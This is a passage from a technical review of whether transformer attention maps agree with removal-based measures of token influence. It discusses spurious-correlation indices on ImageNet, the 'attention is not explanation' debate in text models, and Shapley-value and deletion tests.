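(Only the proportions matter, so the attention weights needn't sum to one.) In both maps, the inside average is 2 and the outside average is 1, which gives an A-TSI of 0.5. Both maps also have an M-TSI of 0.25. Yet the extra attention is all on one patch and the extra influence is all on another, so the correlation between attention and influence across the six patches is −0.2.

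If the 4 in both maps becomes a 3 in another image and a 10 in a third, the two maps still have identical indices in every image, so the indices correlate perfectly across images. Within each image, the correlation across patches is still −0.2. In a real photograph, the indices could agree despite a low patch correlation if the class token attended mainly to a dog's face while the prediction depended on its paws, because both are inside the box.

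The statistic can also miss agreement that exists. Consider two images with four patches each, two of them inside the box. In the first image, attention equals influence plus 7:

- influence: 4, 2 | 1, 1
- attention: 11, 9 | 8, 8

In the second image, both maps are 4, 2 | 2, 2. Attention and influence correlate perfectly across the patches of each image. But the removal-based A-TSI is 0.33 for the first image and 0.67 for the second, while the attention-based A-TSI is 0.80 and 0.67. The attention-based scores rank the images in the wrong order only because the class token spread some attention evenly over the whole first image.

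The low figures for the supervised model are therefore as hard to interpret as the high ones for DINO. They show that its attention gives a poor estimate of the object-to-background ratio, but its attention map might still rank the patches within a single image quite well. Using these figures to judge that ranking risks the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring a relation between individuals (here, patches) from a relation between groups (here, images).

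Kang and colleagues had both maps for every image, so they could have computed the correlation across each image's 196 patches without running the networks again. Until someone does, DINO's correlation of 0.8 is evidence that attention and removal roughly agree on how the object compares with its background, but it doesn't show whether they agree on which parts of the object matter.

### Attention in place of the box

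The indices also need someone to draw a box around every object, so Kang and colleagues tried using attention to avoid that. They treated the most attended patches as the object and all the others as background. The scores themselves still came from removal. They tried the top 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 patches, and correlated the resulting indices with those from the hand-drawn boxes:

| Images | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
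|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.835 |
| All three models correct | M-TSI | 0.487 | 0.200 | 0.429 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.731 |
| At least one model wrong | M-TSI | 0.568 | 0.482 | 0.438 |

The order of the models changes. MAE now has the highest A-TSI correlation on both sets of images, and DINO has the lowest M-TSI correlation on the correctly classified ones. DINO has an advantage when attention replaces removal, but its attention evidently isn't the best choice for every related task.

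One likely reason for the change is that replacing the box uses only the order of the attention weights, not their sizes. In the example where attention equalled influence plus 7, the attention-based index was badly wrong, but the two most attended patches were the two inside the box, so using them as the object would have given the correct A-TSI of 0.33. If MAE's class token attends to every patch to some extent and to the object slightly more, its attention would be a poor substitute for removal but a good one for the box. The supervised model's rise from 0.228 to 0.681 could have the same explanation.

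But the box-replacement figures are also easier to get, because both indices in each pair use the same influence scores and differ only in where they draw the boundary. If one background patch dominates the prediction, it affects both indices in much the same way, as long as both boundaries leave it outside. Kang and colleagues also report the "best-case scenario" among the five patch counts. Their description could mean that they chose one count per model, which would inflate the result slightly, or that they chose the best count for each image, which would inflate it much more because it requires the correct answer from the hand-drawn box.

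A fixed block of patches in the centre of the image would have been a useful baseline. ImageNet photographs usually show the object near the middle, and the 80 central patches would cover about 41% of the image, so this block might well perform respectably without any attention map.

Replacing the box with the most attended patches saves the work of drawing it but no computation, since the method still takes 197 runs per image. Using attention for the scores too would avoid those runs, but the method could then never find a spurious correlation. The most attended patches by definition have more attention than the others, so neither index could exceed 1.

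Kang and colleagues describe attention as a possible proxy for removal influence in DINO, but in the same appendix they warn against using it as a direct replacement for removal in any model, because information mixes across layers and the models have skip connections. They regard attention maps as "qualitative visualizations rather than faithful, quantitative explanations of model behavior". In an earlier version of the paper, they recommended A-TSI for anyone who has to use attention, because M-TSI depends on a single patch on each side of the boundary and is more sensitive to noise.

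### Box size and other shared causes

The attention and removal versions of an index use the same box. Any property of the box that raises or lowers both ratios will make them correlate, even if the maps have nothing else in common.

M-TSI has this problem even with pure noise. Suppose every patch gets a random score from an exponential distribution, where high scores are rare. If the box holds 20 patches, the highest of the 176 scores outside will on average be about 1.6 times the highest inside, because more patches give more chances of a high score. If the box holds 140 patches, the ratio is about 0.8. Two unrelated noise maps would therefore both tend to have a high M-TSI for small boxes and a low one for large boxes, so their indices would correlate. This may explain some of GradCAM's 0.2 to 0.3.

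Noise has no such effect on the average scores inside and outside the box, but A-TSI still rises with box size in real images. A large box probably includes more background, or more parts of the object that the model doesn't need, and both lower the inside average.

The averages by box size roughly limit how much of the correlation box size could explain. For DINO, the average removal-based A-TSI rises from 0.26 for the smallest boxes to 0.37 for the largest, while the standard deviation across images is 0.19. Differences between the size groups can therefore account for at most 8% of the variance, however many images fall in each group. A factor that explains 8% of the variance in one quantity can add at most $\sqrt{0.08}$, or just under 0.3, to its correlation with another. DINO's correlation on these images is 0.806, so box size can't explain most of it, although size differences within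 each group might add a little.

The same calculation is less reassuring for the other models, whose A-TSI depends more on box size. The limit is about 0.45 for the supervised model and 0.56 for MAE. Their actual correlations are lower, at 0.228 and 0.329, so box size could in principle produce all the agreement that attention shows in these two models. Nobody has shown that it does, but comparing images with boxes of similar size would be a simple way to find out.

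Box size may also contribute to MAE's higher correlations on the images that at least one model got wrong. In all three models, the average M-TSI is above the unweighted mean of the four size groups for those 12,458 images and below it for the correctly classified images. Since M-TSI is highest for small boxes, the 12,458 images probably include a larger share of them, which is plausible because small objects are harder to recognise.

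Mistakes in the boxes are another possible shared cause. Kang and colleagues show two photographs from ImageNet's rapeseed class, one with a box around a few plants and the other with a box around the whole field. If the model uses the whole field in both cases, attention and token influence will both fall largely outside the smaller box, and both indices will rise because of how the box was drawn. When exact object outlines replaced the boxes, M-TSI tended to rise slightly and A-TSI to fall.

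GradCAM, however, used the same images and boxes, errors included, and its A-TSI correlations were close to zero. Unless unstable ratios hid a relation, sharing a box therefore doesn't automatically make two A-TSI values correlate. A cleaner control would be a map that gives high scores to the centre of every image, whatever its content. Any correlation between its indices and the removal-based ones would have to come from the boxes and from where photographers place their subjects.

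### Unstable ratios and unequal spread

A-TSI becomes unstable when its denominator, the average influence inside the box, is close to zero. Token influence can be negative, so this average can also change sign. If the outside average is 0.0005, lowering the inside average from 0.002 to 0.0002 raises A-TSI from 0.25 to 2.5. An inside average of −0.0002 gives −2.5, which would look like an image with no spurious correlation, although only the background supports the prediction. Attention weights are always positive, so the attention-based index can't change sign. The two versions can therefore differ most on the images that someone looking for spurious correlations would want to find.

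This problem is likely to be worse when the model is wrong. Token influence is measured for the correct class, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer gives the correct class very little probability, so removing a token can't reduce it much. The influences are then tiny and their ratio is less reliable. For the supervised model, the standard deviation of M-TSI is 0.76 on correctly classified images and 1.64 on misclassified ones.

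Extreme values can also create a correlation. Suppose that 99% of images show no relation between two indices, and the remaining 1% lie ten standard deviations above the rest on both. Pearson's coefficient for the whole set is then 0.5. The ImageNet results may contain such outliers. DINO's M-TSI averages 0.35 on the correctly classified images, but 4.83 for ping-pong balls, 3.69 for space bars and 3.26 for hockey pucks. These objects are small, often just a patch or two, and the model can easily use the table, the keyboard or the rink instead. The same three classes also rank highest for the supervised model and MAE.

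If attention also falls mainly on the surroundings in these photographs, a few images could account for much of the M-TSI correlation. The A-TSI correlation is less sensitive to such images because A-TSI values vary much less. DINO's A-TSI correlation of 0.806 is therefore probably more reliable than its M-TSI correlation of 0.613. A rank correlation would show whether either depends on a few classes.

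Differences in spread also matter because a model whose images vary more gets a higher correlation, even when attention is equally accurate. Suppose attention estimates the removal-based A-TSI with a typical error of 0.20 in two models. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the supervised model, the correlation will be 0.83. If they have DINO's standard deviation of 0.19, it will be 0.69. DINO actually has the highest A-TSI correlation despite having the smallest spread, so unequal spread in the removal-based index can't explain its lead. If anything, the coefficient understates how much more accurate attention is in DINO than in the supervised model.

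### Which networks were compared

Kang and colleagues describe the comparison in the final version of their paper (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) without giving the layer the attention maps come from. The earlier version specifies that they are the class token's weights in the last layer. Neither description explains how they combined the twelve heads, which readout each classifier uses, or whether they froze the DINO and MAE networks or fine-tuned them on labels.

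The MAE model was probably fine-tuned, judging by the number of correct answers. All three models were right on 26,317 of the 38,775 images, or 67.9%. With a frozen network and a linear layer, MAE reaches 68.0% on the full validation set. If Kang and colleagues had used such a classifier, and it was about as accurate on these images as on the rest, the supervised and DINO models would have had to be right on practically every image that MAE got right, which is very unlikely.

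Fine-tuning would help by making the models about equally accurate. A supervised ViT-B/16 that He and colleagues trained from scratch reached 82.3%, close to the figures for fine-tuned DINO and MAE. But labels would then also have shaped the MAE attention map. If DINO was frozen and MAE fine-tuned, the comparison mixes the effects of the original objective and later training with labels.

The missing information about the readout matters even more. If the MAE classifier averaged the patch tokens, the default in *main finetune*, its predictions did not depend on the class token's last-layer attention map. MAE's correlations of 0.29 to 0.58 would have to come from indirect causes, such as the shared boxes or features that the class token attends to and the classifier also uses. The official linear classifier for DINO's ViT-B/16 uses the class token together with the average of the patch tokens,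 so the attention map would describe part of that classifier's input. MAE's lower correlations might then partly reflect the choice of classifier rather than masked autoencoding itself.

Even with identical classifiers, one network per objective would be too few to isolate the effect of the objective, and the public models also differ in other ways. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) lists the training recipes of supervised, DINO and MAE versions of ViT-B/16. MAE training used only simple crops and flips. DINO training also changed the colours and blurred some images, and the supervised recipe added a wide range of random edits and Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels. A model trained to recognise two blended objects at once might well spread its attention differently from one trained only on single photographs.

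Giving every model the same training recipe wouldn't be neutral, because He and colleagues found that random colour changes made MAE worse. A fairer design would train several networks per objective, with different recipes and random starting weights, and check whether results differ more between objectives than within each one. The uncertainty of 0.01 or 0.02 in the existing data comes from the choice of images and doesn't include the choice of networks, which is probably a larger source of error.

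Kang and colleagues suggest that attention may be a suitable proxy for token influence in "discriminative self-supervised models such as DINO", which learn without labels by telling images apart instead of reconstructing them. They tested only one such model. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares how well attention maps outline objects in several newer networks. It finds strong artefacts in DeiT III, a supervised model, and in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP also learns by telling examples apart, so training this way doesn't guarantee a clean attention map. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, had a single patch that looked like an artefact, and a version with extra tokens called registers outlined objects even more clearly. The comparison measures outlines, not token influence, but its results still make it risky to assume that DINO's correlation of 0.8 would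 hold for CLIP, or even for DINOv2.

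## Token-by-token tests in language models

The ImageNet results don't compare attention with removal across the tokens of each input, but experiments on text have done so since 2019. These experiments started a long argument about whether attention explains anything. The early ones used networks with a single attention layer feeding the classifier, which are easier to interpret than a vision transformer. Attention and removal agreed only weakly when the network mixed information between words before that layer, and much more strongly when it didn't.

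### Ranking words by attention and by removal

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as judging film reviews (IMDB), telling baseball posts from hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) and identifying a type of anaemia from hospital notes. In each network, an encoder turns the words into vectors, an attention layer takes a weighted average of them, and a final layer makes the prediction. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each position can carry information from the whole text.

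For each text, Jain and Wallace recorded the attention weights, then removed one word at a time, reran the network and measured how much the output changed. They correlated the two sets of scores within each text and averaged the correlations over the test set.

Their removal score ignores the direction of the change, so it differs slightly from token influence. In the earlier corgi example, attention ranks five of the six pairs of patches in the same order as the drops in score, and ties on the sixth. Ignoring the signs reduces the agreement to three pairs, with two in the opposite order, because removing the ball or the grass then counts as more important than removing the dog's body.

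Kendall's tau, the coefficient they used, is based on this kind of pair counting. With $C$ pairs in the same order on both lists, $D$ pairs in opposite orders and $n$ tokens,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means that the lists rank 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's coefficient, the more common rank correlation. For normally distributed data, a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.44.

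Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients. Where the table gives a range, it covers the different predicted classes:

| Task | Average words | Removal, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
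| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

On IMDB, the correlation between attention and removal influence was statistically significant for almost every review, but significance is easy to reach with 179 words. A ranking that puts about 65% of word pairs in the right order is better than chance, but clearly not a replacement for removal.

### An encoder that keeps words apart

The last column of the table comes from a simpler encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no word affects another before the attention layer. Agreement with removal was also much higher for this encoder, by about 0.375 on average across the tasks, which means that roughly 19 more of every 100 pairs were in the same order.

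We would expect this from the single-layer formula. With the simple encoder, removing a word leaves every other word's vector unchanged, so the class score falls by exactly $a_k(s_k - S)/(1 - a_k)$. Attention omits the evidence term, which is probably the main reason that agreement isn't perfect. With a BiLSTM, removing "terrible" also changes the vectors of the words around it. Those vectors may already have carried much of the meaning of "terrible", in which case the heat map shows attention to that meaning under the surrounding words. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause.

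The contrast isn't a perfectly controlled test of mixing, because the two encoders belong to separately trained networks that may rely on different words. The encoders performed about equally well on the classification tasks, but the simple one did markedly worse at answering questions.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of removal. They set attention weights to zero in the final attention layer and rescaled the rest, leaving the encoder's output unchanged. This is the single-layer operation that the formula describes. They deleted items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the prediction sooner for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Without an encoder, attention did about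 as well as gradients or better, and far fewer deletions were needed to change the prediction. An encoder that mixed only neighbouring words fell in between, at least in the networks that applied attention to words directly. Comparing three degrees of mixing makes it harder to attribute the result to a peculiarity of BiLSTMs.

Serrano and Smith never removed the original words, but mixing still matters because, they argue, a recurrent encoder spreads the useful signal over many positions. In the formula, the tokens then carry similar evidence, so $s_k - S$ is small for all of them, and their order by this difference may have little to do with their attention weights.

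In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information the encoder's vectors carry about the output and compared this with the attention those vectors receive. The correlation was consistently positive for the BiLSTM with the type of attention used in Jain and Wallace's main results. So attention can favour the informative vectors and still rank the words poorly. But the study's statistic pools vectors with the same attention rank across a whole dataset, so it can't show how reliable attention is for a single text.

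### Shuffled and adversarial attention

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but not the words. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had held most of the attention. For one negative film review, in which "waste" had received high attention, the median change was 0.006.

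They then searched for adversarial attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the network had predicted diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because it depended on a few words.

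These experiments test whether a prediction depends on one particular set of weights, not whether the weights match removal scores. The class score is a weighted average of the evidence, so if every vector carries nearly the same evidence, almost any weights give the same answer. If shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction, that is therefore another possible sign of mixing, but it could also mean that the evidence is repeated throughout the text.

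### What the replies established

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the correlation experiments "convincing" but criticized the use of altered weights. They argued that a trained network computes its attention from the text, so weights chosen separately for each text aren't another working model. They also argued that a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

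They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with the attention weights fixed to be equal. This lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against missed cases, only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. There is little reason to expect informative weights from a layer that contributes almost nothing, which may help to explain the very low correlations on 20 Newsgroups. It can't be the whole explanation, because attention contributed just as little on AG News, where the correlations with removal were above 0.3.

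To make the adversarial test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. They found such networks, but the attention usually differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. They then used each set of attention weights in a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task.

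That is a good argument against calling attention arbitrary. But a word can be useful to a second classifier without the first one depending on it, so the result doesn't make attention a substitute for removal. Serrano and Smith's single deletions give a similarly mixed picture. Deleting the most attended item nearly always moved the output more than deleting a random one, yet in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the predicted class. (These figures come from networks whose final attention layer weighs sentences.)

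A more fundamental objection is that neither removal nor gradients are the ground truth. Jain and Wallace agreed, but pointed out that the two generally correlated with each other considerably better than attention did with either. On average, removal's correlation with gradients was more than 0.2 higher than its correlation with attention. One language-inference task was an exception. They used the same comparison to answer the objection that hundreds of irrelevant words, ranked almost at random, had lowered the correlations, since such noise should also have lowered the correlation between removal and gradients.

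This defence may not extend to transformers. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared several newer importance measures, most of them gradient-based, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. The average tau between these measures, excluding pairs of closely related methods, was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention's average tau with them was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT, where they used attention rollout. A longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), reports similar results with Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods.

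This argument is persuasive if the aim is to find the best explanation of a prediction. But for someone who only wants to avoid the computation that removal requires, agreement with removal is by definition the right test, even though a perfect substitute would reproduce any misleading scores that removal gives.

### Later work on transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the early evidence came from classifiers, not from models that generate text. Among transformers, Abnar and Zuidema's small verb-prediction model remains one of the closest analogues to a vision transformer, because it has a class token. In that model, the correlation between attention and the effect of blanking out a word fell to an average of about −0.1 in the third and fourth layers, then partly recovered. Mixing alone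 would be expected to keep lowering the correlation, so the recovery may reflect the last layer's more direct effect on the classifier. The last-layer correlations averaged 0.29 but varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.39, so a sizeable minority of sentences probably had negative correlations.

More recent work suggests that averaging the heads causes much of attention's error in predicting the effects of removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, predicted how removing parts of a prompt would change the probability of a language model's answer. Attention averaged over all layers and heads did poorly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. They learned one coefficient per head from removal experiments, and the weighted sum performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every new answer. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs,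 but only once per model. These tests removed random halves of the tokens or the few highest-scoring ones, so they don't establish how well the method ranks the effects of removing single tokens.

Kang, Han and colleagues applied the same idea to models that reason about images in words, removing whole regions by blocking attention to them. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.40 when the predictions used averaged attention and 0.72 when they used learned head weights. Averaged attention was only slightly better than random scores, which reached 0.31. Random scores probably did this well because keeping more regions helps regardless of their scores.

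Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found a closer match between averaged attention and influence in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They averaged the attention each token receives over all heads and output positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and compared it with a gradient-based measure of influence on the model's outputs. The Spearman correlation was 0.53, or 0.64 when they also weighted attention by the size of the vector that each head writes. This test doesn't remove tokens, and it measures a token's influence on the whole text instead of on one prediction. Still, the improvement from weighting is consistent with the algebra, in which attention weights lack information about what the tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone likewise found that their contribution weights predicted the effects of removing tokens better than raw attention did.

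### From words to patches

The point about mixing should also apply to vision transformers, since patches exchange information in all eleven layers before the last attention map. The text evidence makes weak agreement the default expectation for these models, so a strong correlation like DINO's on ImageNet needs a specific explanation. But a vision transformer has no recurrent encoder, and its skip connections carry each patch's vector forward, so a patch token may keep more of its identity than a word does in a BiLSTM. Experiments that block mixing in image models test this more directly than any analogy with text.

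Redundancy is a bigger problem with images than with text, because an object usually covers many similar patches, while a sentence may contain one decisive word. Most of an image may also be background, whose exact ranking does not matter. Suppose 40 of 196 patches show the object, and attention ranks them all above the background and in the correct order. If the other 156 patches are in random order, tau is still only about 0.37, because 63% of all pairs consist of two background patches. A low tau over a whole image could therefore hide an excellent ranking of the patches that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the same possibility for the top few words of a text.

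The early text results look optimistic for vision transformers because of the class token. In Jain and Wallace's networks, the words reach the classifier only through the attention weights being tested. In a vision transformer, information that the class token gathered in earlier layers bypasses the last attention step. The last attention map could therefore leave out much of what the prediction depends on, even if the patches did not mix with each other.

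## Removing many patches at once, and how far removal can be trusted

The comparisons so far judge attention by how well it matches the effect of removing single patches. But removing one patch has little effect when other patches can make up for the loss, so single-patch removal can miss patches that matter a great deal together. In supervised vision transformers, removing many patches in order of last-layer attention lowers the prediction faster than removing them in order of single-patch influence. A weak correlation between the two measures can therefore come from a flaw in removal rather than in attention, but flaws in removal probably explain only part of the gap between the supervised model and DINO.

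### Two patches that can replace each other

Suppose a network recognises a ring-tailed lemur by its face and its striped tail, each of which fills one patch. The probability is 0.9 if at least one of these patches is present and 0.1 if both are removed. Removing only the face or only the tail leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each patch zero influence. It ranks them no higher than the leaves behind the animal, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

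Now suppose another network needs both the face and the tail, and gives a probability of 0.1 if either is missing. Each patch then has an influence of 0.8, and the two influences add up to twice the effect of removing both.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the patches. A patch's Shapley value is the average rise in probability when it is added, if patches are added one at a time in random order, starting from none. In the network that needs only one of the two patches, the first one added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. In the network that needs both, the second one added raises it by 0.8. Each patch is equally likely to be added first, so both get 0.4 in either network.

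For an image of 196 patches, the Shapley value of patch $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{196} \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, k} \binom{195}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\,p(S \cup \{k\}) - p(S)\,\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of patches that leaves out $k$, $|S|$ is the number of patches in the set, and $p(S)$ is the class probability when only those patches are present. The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of each size, so every size from 0 to 195 has the same total weight of 1/196. Only one set contains all 195 other patches, and its term is the token influence $\Delta_k$. Single-patch removal is therefore one term of the Shapley value, with a weight of 1/196.

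Kang and colleagues point out this relation and call token influence the "main effect" in the Shapley value. That name seems to overstate its role, since the remaining terms hold more than 99% of the weight. They also consider it useful that a token gets zero influence if removing it doesn't change the prediction, but that property is the problem in the lemur example.

Shapley values and single removals suit different purposes. The two lemur networks have the same Shapley values, although removing the tail is harmless in one and ruins the prediction in the other. Testing whether a prediction would hold without a watermark therefore requires single removal. Shapley values are more useful for finding all the patches a network uses, including those with substitutes.

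Shapley values also take far more computation. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that a standard sampling method needed roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million runs per image, which took 30 minutes to 2 hours. They instead trained a second vision transformer to estimate the values in a single run.

### Attention against leave-one-out in supervised models

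Covert and colleagues tested these estimates and several other methods on ViT-Base classifiers for three datasets: ImageNette, which contains ten ImageNet classes; MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal; and photographs of 37 pet breeds. The deletion test removes patches from most to least important and measures the area under the class-probability curve, where a lower area is better. The insertion test starts with no patches and adds them in the same order, and a higher area is better. One of the other methods, RISE, removes many random sets of patches and scores each patch by the average class probability when that patch is present.

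| Order of patches | Deletion, ImageNette | Deletion, X-rays | Deletion, pets | Insertion, ImageNette | Insertion, X-rays | Insertion, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.592 | 0.494 | 0.962 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.938 | 0.845 | 0.837 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.969 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.505 | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
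| Learned Shapley estimates | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.388 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.945 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

On ImageNette, deleting patches in leave-one-out order was only slightly better than deleting them at random, while deleting them in attention order was much better. Attention also beat leave-one-out at deletion on the other two datasets, and on ImageNette with smaller and larger versions of the network, although its score was only 0.04 better in ViT-Large.

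Redundancy is a likely reason. To lower the probability quickly, an ordering has to remove all the patches that can replace one another, but their single-removal scores are close to zero. Insertion is easier because any few good patches are enough. Even a random order scores 0.951 on ImageNette. Leave-one-out did slightly better than attention at insertion on ImageNette and clearly better on the X-rays and pets. Leave-one-out scores can be negative, so patches that count against the class come last, while attention may place them early.

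This isn't an entirely fair test of token influence. Covert and colleagues calculated the leave-one-out scores by setting a patch's pixels to zero, but their tests removed patches by blocking all attention to them, which is equivalent to dropping the tokens. That mismatch may have made leave-one-out look worse. But RISE also used zeroed pixels and did considerably better at deletion on all three datasets, so removing patches in groups helps despite the mismatch. The learned Shapley estimates had an advantage because their training used the same classifier and the same kind of removal as the tests.

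Attention was still far from the best ordering. It covered 61% of the distance from random order to the learned Shapley estimates on ImageNette, 47% on the X-rays and 77% on the pets, while leave-one-out covered 13%, 28% and 42%. So when attention agrees only weakly with single-patch removal in a supervised model, attention may still be the better of two mediocre guides to what the prediction depends on.

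### A faithfulness score that mostly counts patches

Covert and colleagues also report a measure called faithfulness, but a high score on it does not guarantee a good deletion score. On ImageNette, attention has a faithfulness of 0.694, compared with 0.711 for the learned Shapley estimates and 0.140 for leave-one-out. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, has a faithfulness of 0.703, yet its deletion score of 0.942 is about the same as that of a random order.

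The measure removes random sets of patches, adds up the scores of the removed patches, and correlates these totals with the falls in probability. The sets range from no patches to all 196. If every score in a map is positive, removing more patches raises the total, whichever patches they are, and generally lowers the probability further. A blank map that gives every patch a score of 1 would therefore do well.

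The total depends mostly on how many patches are removed, even when a map's scores vary a lot. If the scores' standard deviation is as large as their mean, about 99% of the variation in the total comes from how many patches are missing and only 1% from which ones. The cluster of results near 0.70 is therefore probably close to what counting the missing patches alone would achieve. Leave-one-out scores can be positive or negative, so their total doesn't have to grow with the number removed, which probably explains their low result.

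The results for incorrect classes fit this explanation. Removing patches from a photograph of a parachute tends to raise the probabilities of the other nine classes, because the network becomes less sure of the right one. For those classes, SmoothGrad's score falls to −0.683, and GradCAM's falls from 0.680 for the correct class to −0.672. Attention's score of 0.694 is therefore little evidence that its map is accurate, but its deletion score is much better evidence.

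### Masking in DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP

The tests above cover only supervised classifiers. Erel and colleagues ran a masking experiment on supervised, CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 models, but not on MAE. Using 5,000 ImageNet images, they progressively blocked attention to the highest-ranked tokens and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, as a share of the original accuracy, so lower is again better. Their measure, TokenRank, also counts attention that reaches a token indirectly through other tokens.

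| Ranking of tokens | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Centre patch's attention | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Total attention from all tokens | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Class-token attention improves on a random order by 0.46 in the supervised models, 0.32 in DINO, 0.27 in CLIP and 0.19 in DINOv2. The gain is largest in the supervised models, even though they had the weakest correlations in the ImageNet comparison by Kang and colleagues.

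The two results are compatible because they concern different attention weights. Erel and colleagues ranked the tokens separately in every head and blocked them only in the first half of the layers, since blocking more layers made accuracy fall too quickly to compare the rankings. The experiment therefore doesn't test the last-layer, head-averaged map. In those early layers, the centre patch's attention also did at least as well as the class token's in all four groups.

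The design also somewhat favours attention, because blocking a token that receives half of a head's attention changes that head's output more than blocking one that receives a hundredth, unless the heavily attended token carries nearly average information. Finally, the groups contain networks of different sizes, so small differences between training methods are hard to interpret.

### Recent results for rollout

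Attention rollout did worse than last-layer attention on all three datasets in the ViT-Base tests. Two studies from 2026 report mixed results for rollout.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, removed patches from a ViT-B/16, first in order from most to least important and then in reverse. Their score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, while three methods that produce a separate map for each class scored between 0.34 and 0.38. The gap was much wider on photographs with two labelled classes, where rollout scored 0.15 against 0.40 to 0.46 on PASCAL VOC and 0.18 against 0.40 to 0.44 on COCO. We would expect this because rollout gives the same map whichever class is being explained. The study has no results for last-layer attention, so it doesn't show whether rollout improves on it.

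Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a ViT-Tiny to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafer maps. Rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, better than last-layer attention at 0.367 and a random order at about 0.48 (lower is better). On photographs of manufactured objects, rollout again did better than last-layer attention, with 0.770 against 0.857, but both did worse than RISE, which scored 0.656.

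Network size may explain part of the disagreement. In the ImageNette tests by Covert and colleagues, rollout and last-layer attention were nearly tied in ViT-Tiny, at 0.698 and 0.702, but rollout did clearly worse in ViT-Small and ViT-Base. ViT-Tiny has three heads per layer and ViT-Base has twelve, so averaging the heads may discard less in the smaller network. The images are also very different, which could matter just as much.

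The wafer experiment casts more doubt on removal itself. When Jia and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 for the same trained network. This increase is larger than the gap between rollout and a random order in the original test. On a wafer map, empty background has the value zero, so zeroing a defect erases it, whereas blurring may leave part of it visible. Neither replacement is obviously wrong, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same heat map.

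### When patches go missing

The wafer result shows that what replaces a patch can affect the prediction, which is also how missingness bias arises. In examples from Kang and colleagues, ResNet-50, an image classifier without a transformer, classified a corgi as a doormat and a tennis ball as a mousetrap when parts of the photographs were covered. Vision transformers gave the right answers when the same patches were dropped from the sequence.

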